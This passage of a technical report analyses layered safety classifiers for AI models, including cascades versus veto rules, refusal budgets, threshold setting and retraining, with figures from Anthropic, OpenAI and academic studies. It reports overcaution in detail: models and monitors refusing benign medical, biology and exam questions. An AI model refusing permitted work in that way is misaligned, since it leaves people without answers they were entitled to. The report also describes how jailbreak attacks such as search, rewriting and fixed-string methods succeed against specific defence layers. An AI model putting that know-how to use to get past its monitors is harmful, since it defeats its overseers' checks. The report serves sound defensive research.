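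Complaints can also understate a problem, because users who leave quietly file no bug reports and those whose tool switches models silently may never notice. But complaints still help an operator decide where to look. For example, an operator could easily check Famulare's explanation by disconnecting the disease databases, sending "hello!" again several times, and seeing whether the flags stop.

Some of the consequences that users describe are much better documented than others. Adiniaev and colleagues found that the safeguards cut off 8.2% of the 257 answers that Fable 5 began to write. They consider this more worrying than a handover to Opus 4.8, because a patient may read an alarming first half without the qualification that would have followed. They did not record Opus 4.8's replies to the 243 questions it received, so their study cannot show how many people got a worse answer or none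 at all. Vals AI's results suggest that the loss was small for exam questions, since Opus 4.8 answered most of the blocked science questions correctly.

Blocked questions plausibly cause lost work, but there is little data on how much. The launch-week test ran Claude Code from a script, and a blocked question produced an error instead of a handover. According to the test's report, one such error can halt the whole job when an agent delegates to others, but the report doesn't include how often that happened.

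Users also commonly reword a request after a refusal, and some evidence suggests that small changes matter. Fable 5 answered "Can high blood pressure cause blue lips?" but handed over the same question about low blood pressure. However, these are different medical questions, and because Fable 5's output can vary between attempts, the different results may only be chance. Asking each version ten times would settle whether they are.

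There is also no count of how many people moved to another model. The immunologist quoted by NDTV Profit said he would stop wasting time on Fable, and others threatened to cancel their subscriptions. An operator can get better evidence by checking what share of users in each field are still active a month after their first refusal, compared with similar users who had none.

An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to The Register that the safeguards had been too strict. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had recently joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch."

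In its August post on biology, Anthropic defends its safeguards by saying that waiting for more precise ones would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It also argues that Fable 5 could give a weapons developer abilities unavailable anywhere else. Some critics accepted part of this reasoning. Suiche, whose request for secure code had gone to the older model, told Franceschi-Bicchierai that it was better to block too many people at launch and relax the limits later.

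An anonymous biologist disputes the premise in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post from June 2026. The biologist mainly objects that outsiders cannot inspect the tests behind Anthropic's claims about biological risk. As a reason not to take those claims on trust, the post lists apparent errors in a biology benchmark that Anthropic released, including a question about a human organ whose data seem to come from a mouse. The post contains no measurements of refusals, and mistakes in one benchmark do not show that the risk assessments are wrong. But those assessments need checking, because the case for the block depends on how much Fable 5 adds to what a weapons developer could already do. If it adds little, the block placed a heavy burden on patients and students for a small benefit. A few months of weaker answers about mitochondria were a modest sacrifice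 if the company is right about the model's abilities.

In Anthropic's own tests, the August update removed most biology handovers while still blocking dual-use research. This suggests that most of the handovers at launch happened because the classifier Anthropic had in June was imprecise. It doesn't mean that Anthropic could have had the better classifier ready at launch.

### Requests that experts cannot label

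Every group's false refusal rate depends on someone's judgement of which requests were benign, and in biology it can be impossible to tell from the text. Researchers have to grow a virus to make a live vaccine from it, and Anthropic points out that capable attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. In September 2026, the company reported that it could not tell whether a grant proposal about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, was for legitimate research or weapons work.

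The studies described above avoid such cases in different ways. Wintermute and colleagues treat a task as legitimate if it resembles published work, but publication of a method does not guarantee that a stranger should get help with it. Adiniaev and colleagues took their questions from a collection of ordinary health searches and did not have anyone confirm that each was benign. The lack of such a check hardly matters for a question about surviving ovarian cancer, but it could decide the result for a request to modify a virus.

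An operator can let reviewers mark refused requests as "unclear" and then report the false refusal rate as a range. Suppose that a stack receives 100 requests from virologists, answers 70 that are plainly benign and refuses 30. Reviewers judge 20 of the refused requests to be benign, 2 to be dangerous and 8 to be unclear. If all the unclear requests were dangerous, the stack refused 20 of 90 benign requests, or 22%. If all were benign, it refused 28 of 98, or 29%. Either rate would be a serious problem for virologists. If the reviewers had been forced to choose, the operator would have got a single number that looked more certain than it was, and two reviewers with different views of the risk could have reported different numbers for the same stack.

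## Letting one layer check another instead of giving each a veto

Under a veto rule, the nurse who asks about castor beans is refused if any one layer wrongly flags her question as dangerous. In a cascade, a flag from the first layer only sends her question to a second layer, which either blocks it or lets it through. She is refused only if both layers wrongly flag it.

### How a cascade changes the arithmetic

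In a cascade, the first layer scores every request. Requests that score below a threshold go ahead without reaching the second layer. The second layer scores the rest, usually with a larger model that would cost too much to run on all traffic. The cascade stops a request only if both layers flag it. Doctors similarly follow a positive screening test with a more accurate one before treating anyone.

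Suppose the first layer has a false positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 99%, the second has rates of 1% and 95%, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 benign requests, the first layer flags 500 and the second flags 5 of those, so the cascade refuses 0.05%. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the first layer flags 9,900 and the second stops 9,405 of them. The other 595 get through, 100 because the first layer missed them and 495 because the second wrongly cleared them.

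| Arrangement | Benign requests refused | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| First layer alone | 5% | 1% |
| Second layer alone | 1% | 5% |
| Veto rule | 5.95% | 0.05% |
| Cascade | 0.05% | 5.95% |

The veto and the cascade have exactly opposite results here because each layer's false positive rate equals the other's miss rate. For any two independent layers with false positive rates p₁ and p₂ and detection rates d₁ and d₂, the cascade's rates are:

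benign requests refused = p₁p₂

harmful requests missed = 1 − d₁d₂

When a cascade replaces the veto, the layers' misses add up instead of their false refusals. The change lowers the false refusal rate by 5.9 percentage points and raises the miss rate by the same amount. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, it prevents 9,999 false refusals for each extra harmful request it lets through. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm answering one such request could do.

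The cascade compares more favourably with the second layer alone, cutting false refusals from 1% to 0.05% while raising misses only from 5% to 5.95%. The operator can then give up some of that gain to catch more misuse. If lowering the second layer's threshold raises its false positive rate to 10% and its detection rate to 99%, the cascade refuses 0.5% of benign requests and misses about 2% of harmful ones. Both rates are lower than those of the second layer alone at its original threshold.

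### When both layers make the same mistake

The 0.05% depends on the layers making unrelated mistakes. If they tend to flag the same benign requests, the second layer confirms more of the first layer's wrong flags. The correlation formula for two layers gives the share that both flag, which is exactly what the cascade refuses:

| Correlation on benign requests | First layer's wrong flags that the second confirms | Refused by the cascade | Refused under a veto |
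|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.05% | 5.95% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.27% | 5.73% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.48% | 5.52% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 0.70% | 5.30% |
| 0.44 (the maximum) | 20% | 1.00% | 5.00% |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes the cascade's false refusal rate five times as high, while the veto's rate hardly changes. The cascade's rate cannot exceed the second layer's own rate of 1%, because the cascade refuses a request only if the second layer would refuse it too. At that limit, the first layer prevents no false refusals and only saves computation.

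If two layers tend to wrongly flag the same requests, assuming that their errors are independent overstates the false refusal rate when each has a veto, but understates it in a cascade, where the second layer checks the first layer's flags. An operator should therefore measure the second layer's false positive rate on benign requests that the first layer has already flagged. Suppose the second layer clears all of 300 such requests. By the rule of three, it probably confirms fewer than 1% of the first layer's wrong flags. If the first layer wrongly flags 5% of benign requests, the cascade would then wrongly refuse less than about 0.05% of them. Finding 300 wrongly flagged requests would take about 6,000 benign requests, but the more expensive second layer has to score only the flagged ones.

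A cascade works best when its two layers wrongly flag different benign requests and miss the same attacks, which is the reverse of what works best for a veto. Most of the monitor pairs that Karne tested came close to this. Giving each monitor in a pair a veto led to refusals of 1.5% to 1.9% of benign prompts, but a cascade would have refused only 0.1% to 0.5%.

Sensitive vocabulary is one reason why layers make the same mistakes. The two layers described earlier each wrongly flag 10% of benign biology requests. Giving each layer a veto refuses 19% of a biologist's benign requests, while a cascade would refuse only 1%, although almost all the remaining false refusals would still affect biologists.

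### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades to protect Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the earlier one, a small language model screened every exchange and escalated those it flagged to a model roughly three times as large. The researchers set the small model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their collected attacks, and it escalated about 10% of all traffic, which it would have refused if it had a veto.

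This cascade refused 0.036% of production queries, only slightly less than the 0.038% refused by a single classifier that scored everything. The drop would have been much bigger if the two models' errors were independent. If the larger model alone would have flagged about 0.038% of queries, and the small model had escalated an unrelated 10%, the cascade would have refused about 0.004%. Most likely, the small model escalated nearly everything the larger model would have flagged. The comparison is rough, because the single classifier was an older model and some of the flags may have been correct.

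The earlier cascade clearly saved computation. It needed less than a fifth as much as the single classifier, though much of that saving came from a more efficient large model.

The later system, which the researchers designed for production, replaces the small language model with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. The probe monitors every exchange while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system consults a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, and combines the two scores:

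final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are logits, so zero means a 50% chance that the exchange is harmful, and higher numbers mean a higher chance. Suppose the system refuses whenever the final score is above zero. If the probe gives a benign question a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −2 (a 12% chance of harm), the final score is 0.2 and the system refuses. A strict cascade would have let the question through based on the classifier's score alone.

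When the system combines the scores, a low score from the classifier no longer automatically cancels a high one from the probe. The system can therefore refuse a request that the classifier alone would have allowed, so the limit on a strict cascade's false refusals no longer applies. However, a high probe score can also stop an attack that the classifier would have wrongly allowed.

The researchers tested this system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Of all queries, the probe escalated about 5.5% and the final score flagged 0.05%, so the second step cleared more than 99% of the escalated queries. Testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness, a rate of 0.005 per 1,000 attempts.

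Here is how the paper compares its four systems, with computation measured relative to the older design:

| System | Computation | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that scores question and answer together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
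| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The older design's rate of 0.073% is far below the original study's 0.38%, largely because Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the design and set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Counting queries instead of conversations may also have lowered the rate.

The researchers used the same 0.1% target for the single classifier and for the larger model in the earlier cascade. The refusal rates in the table therefore partly reflect a design choice, and the systems ran at different times and protected different models, so the rates are weak evidence about which arrangement is best for benign users. The older design still refused almost twice as many queries as the single classifier. A veto rule would produce that result if each of the older design's two classifiers flagged about 0.038% of queries and they rarely flagged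 the same ones. It is unclear whether the 0.1% target applied to each classifier or to the pair, so this is only one possible explanation.

The production system refused about 40% more queries than the earlier cascade, a difference of 0.014 percentage points, which matters little to most users. An operator who cared only about false refusals would still have chosen the earlier cascade, but the production system had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses and used an eighth of the computation. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

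Scientists have more reason to worry, because the probe alone was more likely than the separate classifiers to flag benign scientific requests. In a cascade, such a mistake often leads only to a second check, which the user may never notice. But the probe's score makes up 55% of the final score, so some of its bias against scientific requests may affect the decision. Cunningham and colleagues don't give a refusal rate for scientific requests under the combined system.

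The researchers have evidence that the probe and the classifier make different errors, but they measured the correlation on attacks, so the two could still wrongly flag the same chemistry question. In the experiments, they also trained the probe on scores from another of their classifiers, which might have taught it some of the same mistakes.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

In July 2025, OpenAI described a cascade for monitoring biology content in the system card (a published safety report) for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use other tools. A fast classifier first checks only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, compares the content with OpenAI's list of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it. The cascade covers the user's messages, the agent's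 calls to outside tools and the final answer.

OpenAI set the topic filter's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. In tests, it caught 96.0%, and 73.7% of the content it flagged was about biology. The other flags, about a quarter, were wrong, but each would lead only to a second check.

The reasoning model's mistakes matter more to users. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 83.8% of the content it should have stopped, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. The share of permitted content it wrongly flagged depends on how much of the set was harmful, which OpenAI did not state. That share would be 46% if half of the examples were harmful and 11% if a fifth were. OpenAI acknowledged that its emphasis on catching dangerous content would sometimes block safe uses.

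A topic filter protects people who work on other subjects but does very little for biologists. Suppose it escalates 96% of benign biology requests and 2% of other benign requests, and that the reasoning model would wrongly block 5% of benign biology and 0.1% of everything else. The table shows what the filter changes:

| Benign requests | Refused by the reasoning model alone | Refused by both tiers together |
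|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4.8% |
| Other subjects | 0.1% | 0.002% |

The nurse's question about ricin would almost certainly reach the reasoning model, so whether she gets an answer depends on that model's accuracy. A first layer that looks for signs of harm, like Anthropic's probe, could in principle clear her question immediately, but it could also miss a dangerous request that a topic filter would have escalated.

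By July 2026, the design had more parts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that also covers cybersecurity and has several topic classifiers in its first tier. A flag from any one of them sends the content to the reasoning model. The classifiers' false positives add up as they would under a veto rule, but they trigger more second checks, and a request fails only if the reasoning model also flags it.

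For higher-risk uses of its two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations while it writes. If a classifier detects a dangerous pattern, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check runs, and resumes it if the check finds the content harmless. If the first layer flags an answer wrongly, the user only has to wait briefly, provided the second check gets it right.

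The reasoning model also enforces OpenAI's policy on dual-use work, which blocks help with troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses, for example, unless the user belongs to an organisation with special access. A more accurate second tier would still refuse this help to a virologist without such access. The policy may partly explain why OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the tasks that Wintermute and colleagues adapted from published research, many of which were dual-use.

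OpenAI kept the two tiers for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested the model with its safeguards in place and found that they allowed 95.3% of benign requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. The newer model refused nearly five times as many benign requests, even though both used the same kind of cascade. It also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2%. These rates include both the model's own refusals and the monitor's blocks, so they don't show which layer became stricter.

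### What a cascade cannot fix

The second layer cannot catch harmful requests that the first layer misses, because it never receives them. In the example with detection rates of 99% and 95%, the cascade would miss 1% of harmful requests even if the second layer were perfect. Attackers also have an easier task than when each layer has a veto, because getting past either layer is enough.

The usual remedy is to set a low threshold for escalation from the first layer, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did. This takes more computation and sends more benign requests to a layer that might wrongly block them. An operator can test whether the threshold is low enough by running known harmful prompts through the first layer and counting those it fails to escalate. Reviewing a random sample of live requests that the first layer passed can reveal other gaps, but if misuse is rare, even a large sample may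 contain none.

A cascade also reduces false refusals only for the layers inside it. OpenAI points out in its GPT-5 system card that a dangerous request has to get past both the model's own refusals and the monitor. So does a benign one. If the model refuses 2% of benign requests by itself and a cascade independently refuses 0.05%, the formula for a veto stack gives:

1 − (0.98 × 0.9995) ≈ 2.05%

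If each of the two classifiers had a veto, the total false refusal rate would have been 7.8%, so the cascade helps a great deal. But improving the cascade further would barely lower the rate, because the model causes nearly all of the remaining false refusals.

The model can account for a large share of false refusals. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 without the monitor on a set of benign requests about advanced biology, the model avoided unnecessary refusals only 69.6% of the time. Even a perfect monitor would have left about 30% of those requests without a proper answer. That share was about 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for GPT-6 Astra. Because these figures exclude the monitor, the improvement must have come from changes to the model.

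OpenAI says it trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that their errors are less correlated. This makes it harder for one attack to defeat both, but it may also add false refusals because the model and the monitor each have a veto.

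## Setting thresholds to a refusal budget for the whole stack

When either of two layers can block a request, as with OpenAI's model and its monitor, their false refusals add up. An operator who sets each threshold separately can end up with a total that nobody chose. It is better to first set a refusal budget, the highest false refusal rate that the operator accepts for the whole stack. The operator then divides this budget among the layers, uses benign traffic to set each layer's threshold to match its share, tests the assembled stack and adjusts the thresholds.

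### Fixing the budget

The budget should reflect how much a false refusal affects the user. In a chat, a rate of 0.5% leaves one harmless question in 200 unanswered, and most people can rephrase it. For an agent that makes 100 calls per session, 0.5% per call would interrupt about 39% of sessions if the calls were independent. To be sure of interrupting at most 5% of those sessions, whether or not the calls are independent, an operator needs a budget of 0.05% per call.

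A stack can meet a limit on its average refusal rate while refusing a large share of nurses' questions. The operator can therefore add a limit for each field that matters, such as 5% for clinical questions alongside 0.5% overall, and require the stack to meet all the limits.

The main model's refusals use up part of the budget first, since they have no threshold to adjust. If the model refuses 0.2% of ordinary benign requests, about 0.3% remains for the other layers. In some fields, the main model uses up the whole budget. GPT-5.4 did not properly answer about 30% of OpenAI's benign requests about advanced biology, so no classifier thresholds could have met a 5% limit there.

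### Dividing it among the layers

Suppose that 0.5% remains for four layers. The simplest division gives each a quarter, or 0.125%. If the layers err independently, the exact equal share for k layers and a budget of α is:

1 − (1 − α)^(1/k) = 1 − 0.995^(1/4) ≈ 0.1252%

The difference is too small to matter, and simple division keeps the stack within budget however correlated the layers' refusals are, because a veto stack's refusal rate cannot exceed the sum of its layers' rates.

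Equal shares waste budget when some layers are better than others. Karne's measurements show how much. Suppose the four layers are WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and two monitors that read the protected model's activations. One of these, Latent Guard, compares the activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. The other, an attention probe, learns how much weight to give each part of the prompt. Here is how many of the 344 hard requests each one caught:

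| Layer | Caught at 0.1% false positives | Caught at 0.5% | Extra caught per 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 46 | 123 | 19.3 |
| Latent Guard | 24 | 66 | 10.5 |
| Attention probe | 7 | 47 | 10.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6 | 14 | 2.0 |

The last column assumes a straight line between the two measured points. On that assumption, four layers with equal shares of 0.125% together catch about 93 requests, but only if no two layers catch the same one.

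The operator can instead allocate the budget in steps of 0.1 points, giving each step to the layer that would catch the most with it. The first step goes to WildGuard, which catches 46. The second goes to Latent Guard, which catches 24 with it, while WildGuard would catch only 19 more. The remaining three go to WildGuard, so it ends up with 0.4%, Latent Guard with 0.1% and the other two layers with nothing. The total caught is about 128, over a third more than with equal shares.

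The same rule can be written as a formula. Let cᵢ(pᵢ) be the misuse that layer i catches at a false positive rate of pᵢ. If each layer's returns diminish as its rate rises, the best division gives every layer that receives a share the same slope:

c₁′(p₁) = c₂′(p₂) = …

If one layer's slope is higher than another's, moving a little budget to it catches more misuse for the same number of false refusals.

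These totals are too high if the layers catch some of the same requests. WildGuard alone, with the full 0.5% budget, caught 123 requests. Giving Latent Guard a share of the budget is therefore worthwhile only if WildGuard misses nearly all of the 24 requests that Latent Guard catches. The rates are also imprecise, because at 0.1% each threshold is set from only ten flagged prompts out of 10,000. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

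The division depends even more on which harmful requests the operator counts. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three wordings, from indirect to blunt. The protected model, Gemma-4-31B, answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight tries, but only 12 of the blunt ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and WildGuard flagged 99%, so an operator who tested only on blunt requests would have reason to give the two filters similar shares of the refusal budget. But Llama Guard 3 caught 4% of the indirect requests that the model answered, while WildGuard caught 47%. The operator should count only the harmful requests that the rest of the stack would let through, because catching a request that the model would have refused anyway adds no protection.

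Karne also tested pairs of monitors under a veto rule, with equally strict thresholds set so that each pair flagged 1% of benign prompts in total. The best pair missed 163 of the 344 requests. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 using the whole 1% budget, and all seven monitors together missed 184.

The gap between 153 and 163 is within the margin of error, but the second monitor clearly added very little. This counts against splitting the budget equally more than against stacking, because an operator who can divide the budget freely can always match the best single layer by giving that layer all of it.

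There is still a reason to give a second layer part of the refusal budget. Karne's requests were reworded but not designed to defeat a particular monitor, and if one layer has nearly all the budget, an attacker who finds a way past it has got past the whole stack.

### Setting the thresholds together

Dividing the refusal budget among layers leaves some of it unused if they flag some of the same benign requests. In Karne's tests, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard each flagged 1% of benign prompts but only 1.5% together. If they overlapped to the same degree when each was set to flag 0.5%, an operator with a 1% budget would refuse only 0.75% of benign prompts.

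To use the rest, the operator runs all the layers on the same benign requests and saves every score. From these scores, the operator can count how many requests would get at least one flag under any combination of thresholds. Ten candidate thresholds for each of four layers make 10,000 combinations, which can all be checked without running the models again. Among the combinations that stay within the budget, the operator picks the one that catches the largest number of harmful requests. This method works only for layers that score requests without changing them.

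The best of 10,000 combinations will look better than it is, because some combinations fit the sample by luck. Cunningham and colleagues had a small version of this problem, because they used the same attacks to choose the weights for averaging two classifiers' scores and to measure the result. The bias is probably slight there, since equal weights did nearly as well for the pairs that included a probe. An operator who compares thousands of settings should expect a larger bias and needs a fresh sample to measure the best setting.

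Some layers are hard to set precisely. The scores of gpt-oss-safeguard bunch so close to the maximum of 1 that Karne's threshold for a 1% false positive rate was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts on the test requests changed from one run to the next. When Karne aimed for false positive rates of 5% and 10%, the actual rates were 4.0% and 7.2%. An operator who uses such a layer should measure how many false refusals it causes at the few settings it allows, then set the other layers' thresholds to fit the rest of the refusal budget.

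### A guarantee and its assumptions

Even on a fresh sample, a stack with a measured false refusal rate of 0.5% could have a higher true rate. Neyman–Pearson classification methods, which cap one kind of error and then minimize the other, give a rule for how much margin to leave.

The operator first decides on a path from lenient to strict along which all the thresholds tighten together, for example in the proportions found above. The next step is to draw a new sample of n benign requests and find the strictest setting on the path that refuses at most k of them. With a budget of B and an accepted risk δ of exceeding it, k is the largest number for which:

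P(X ≤ k) ≤ δ, where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability B

In other words, a stack whose true rate was exactly B would refuse k or fewer of the sample with a probability of at most δ. For a budget of 0.5% and a 5% risk of exceeding it, the rule gives these limits:

| Benign requests in the sample | Refusals allowed | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0% |
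| 3,000 | 8 | 0.27% |
| 30,000 | 129 | 0.43% |

With 3,000 requests, the operator has to leave nearly half of the budget unused to guard against an unlucky sample, but with 30,000, only about a seventh. A related method, conformal risk control, would allow 14 refusals in 3,000, but it limits only the average refusal rate over many repetitions of the procedure, so any one stack set up that way would have an almost even chance of exceeding the budget.

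The guarantee doesn't require the layers to be independent, and it doesn't depend on what attackers do. It does require that:

- the sampled requests are independent of each other and come from the same traffic as future requests
- all of them are really benign
- the operator chose the path before seeing the sample
- no layer changes afterwards.

It puts no limit on how much misuse the stack will miss.

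The first of these assumptions fails when the mix of traffic changes. Suppose a stack refuses 20% of benign biology requests and 0.3% of all others. If biology makes up 1% of benign traffic, the overall rate is 0.497%, just within the budget. If the start of a university term raises that share to 3%, the overall rate rises to 0.89%, which is over the budget even though no threshold has changed.

Refusals can also change the traffic the stack receives, because users who are refused may reword the same question and resend it several times, or leave. An operator who records a separate false refusal rate for each field can recalculate the average when the mix of fields shifts, but needs a new sample if the requests within a field change.

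### Thresholds that do not carry over

Before launch, an operator usually has no traffic of their own and has to set thresholds on a public collection. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this for the two probes in their seven-layer stack, aiming to block 1% of a set of 805 general instructions. They then measured what the same thresholds blocked elsewhere:

| Benign prompts | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on an early layer |
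|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Matched prompts from JailbreakBench | 26% | 7% |
| OR-Bench | 15% | 1% |

No fixed correction would repair these thresholds. The middle probe's rate is about 14 times as high on the matched prompts as on the general instructions, and about eight times as high on OR-Bench; the early probe's rate is about five times as high on the matched prompts as on the general instructions, but slightly lower on OR-Bench.

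This happens partly because the probes react to a prompt's source as well as its harmfulness. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often each probe scores a random prompt from one group higher than a random prompt from another, where 50% is chance. The early probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones 64% of the time, but it ranked prompts from one harmless collection above those from another 87% of the time. A threshold on such a score mostly reflects the style and subject matter of the collection used to set it.

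The choice of collection used to set thresholds also affects how much misuse the stack catches. Karne's monitors, set to flag 1% of WildChat, flagged more than 1% of a second collection, LMSYS-Chat. Stricter thresholds that flagged 1% of LMSYS-Chat flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. With these stricter thresholds, Qwen3Guard missed 330 of the 344 hard requests instead of 245, and the attention probe missed 328 instead of 259. Two operators could therefore report a 1% false positive rate for the same classifier but have very different protection if they measured that rate on different collections.

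Thresholds can also be too lenient. Cunningham and colleagues used a target of 0.1% on WildChat for three systems, which then refused only 0.036% to 0.073% of production queries. If Anthropic was willing to refuse up to 0.1%, it could have flagged more queries and probably caught more attacks.

Public data is therefore good enough for provisional thresholds. The operator can then log the layers' flags on live traffic without enforcing them, and reset the thresholds before the layers start to block anyone. Retraining a classifier changes its scores, so each retrained version needs a new threshold.

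### Adjusting the stack and removing layers

The assembled stack may still exceed the budget, especially if some layers change the model's input. Making one layer more lenient helps only with requests that no other layer refuses, so the operator should start with the layer that wrongly refuses many requests the others would allow and catches little misuse the others would miss. If that layer catches too little misuse to justify its false refusals even at a very lenient setting, the operator should remove it and can give its share of the budget to a better one.

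Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show why it takes more than one kind of attack to make that decision. They tested each layer against three. A search program combined stock sentences into long, fluent prompts. A second language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own requests. The third attack added the same fixed string of text to every request. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Vicuna-7B with one layer in place, next to the refusals that the layer added on 100 matched benign prompts:

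| Layer | Benign refusals added | Search attack | Rewriting attack | Fixed string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% | 32% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 0 | 72% | 24% | 0% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 0 | 74% | 24% | 32% |
| Probe on an early layer | 7 | 75% | 21% | 32% |
| Vote over scrambled copies | 12 | 65% | 19% | 5% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 18 | 73% | 21% | 29% |
| Guard model | 18 | 3% | 19% | 0% |
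| Standing instruction | 31 | 75% | 7% | 13% |

An operator who tested only the search attack would keep the guard model and drop the standing instruction, which causes the most false refusals and gives no protection against that attack. Against the rewriting attack, the standing instruction is the most effective layer and the guard model hardly helps. The rewriting attack had only a thirtieth as many attempts as the search, so more attempts might also defeat the standing instruction. The searches against defended models started from prompts that had already worked without a defence, so a success rate slightly above the undefended rate does not mean that a layer helped the attacker.

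The two probes are the best candidates for removal because they add 7 and 18 refusals, and neither lowers any attack's success rate by more than 3 points. The filter for improbable wording should stay, since it stopped the fixed string completely and refused no benign prompts. Removing the filter for unusual tokens would save a little computation but would not reduce refusals.

A high block rate can make a layer look more useful than it is. The middle probe blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests, but Vicuna already refused most of these, so the probe only reduced the share that succeeded from 7% to 3%. On Llama-2, the probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but almost none of those 514 would have succeeded without it.

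Combining weak layers can also add many false refusals for little extra protection. Of the layers other than the guard model, the vote over scrambled copies was the strongest against the search attack. Adding the other five lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 57%, but raised refusals of the matched benign prompts from 20% to 82%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

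### Retraining a layer

Retraining can reduce both missed harmful requests and false positives, which changing the threshold cannot do. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests together with harmless ones, each time resetting its threshold so that it still flagged 1% of WildChat. The table shows how many of 105 new hard requests it caught, and its false positive rates on ordinary prompts, the same prompts in indirect wording, and XSTest's safe prompts with alarming words.

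| Training data | Hard requests caught | Ordinary prompts | Indirect wording | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words | 88% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

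In the third row, the classifier's training data had indirect wording only in harmful requests, so it learned to treat such wording as a warning sign. Adding harmless examples with the same wordings fixed this. For the last row, Karne added harmless requests that contain alarming words and penalized changes to the original classifier's scores on harmless text.

The rate on ordinary prompts stays near 1% throughout, while the rate on XSTest rises from 1 prompt in 250 to between 12 and 34 in 250. An operator whose budget covers only ordinary traffic would not notice that the retrained classifier flags many more questions like the nurse's. This is another reason to set a separate limit for hard benign requests.

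The retrained classifier is nevertheless better at a similar level of protection. Its final version caught 60% of the hard requests at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat and none of XSTest. The original caught 62% only at a threshold that flagged 5% of WildChat and 8% of XSTest.

Training on harmless requests that sound dangerous can reduce false positives, but it can also make a classifier miss real attacks. When Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench to the training data in the second row, false positives fell on all three benign sets, including a drop from 13.7% to 9.6% on XSTest. But the classifier then caught only 4% of the hard requests, a failure that the benign results alone would not have shown. Many attacks use the same indirect style as OR-Bench, and the classifier had learned to treat it as harmless.

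Retraining the main model can also reduce its false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) split each refusal used in safety training into a stock apology and an explanation of why the request is dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on both parts, and 71% after training on the explanations alone. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

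Explanations that named the specific act worked even better, with the model answering 80% of the safe prompts and complying with 4% and 5% of the harmful ones. These were small models trained on only 256 safety examples, so the method may not work as well on a commercial model. But Kim and Kim report both kinds of error, so readers can weigh the extra answers to safe prompts against any increase in compliance with harmful ones.

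### What the 85% and 60% reductions show

Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifier after deployment, in an August 2026 update that cut biology handovers by about 85%. It first rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback, and produced new training data from the revised rules.

A drop like this can come from a better classifier, a more lenient threshold or a change in policy, and only a better classifier gives up no protection. Anthropic kept its policy of blocking dual-use research. It says the classifier has become better at distinguishing benign from dual-use requests, and it also made the threshold more lenient, so many requests in the old safety margin now get through. The company does not say how much each change contributed.

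The evidence about misuse is much thinner. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but gives no detection rate. Suppose that 1,000 handovers at launch consisted of 900 benign requests and 100 that the rules were meant to stop. The published 85% drop would leave 150 handovers, but it doesn't show how many of those are benign. The new classifier could still stop all 100 and wrongly flag 50 benign requests, or it could stop only 60, wrongly flag 90 and let the model answer 40 requests that it should not.

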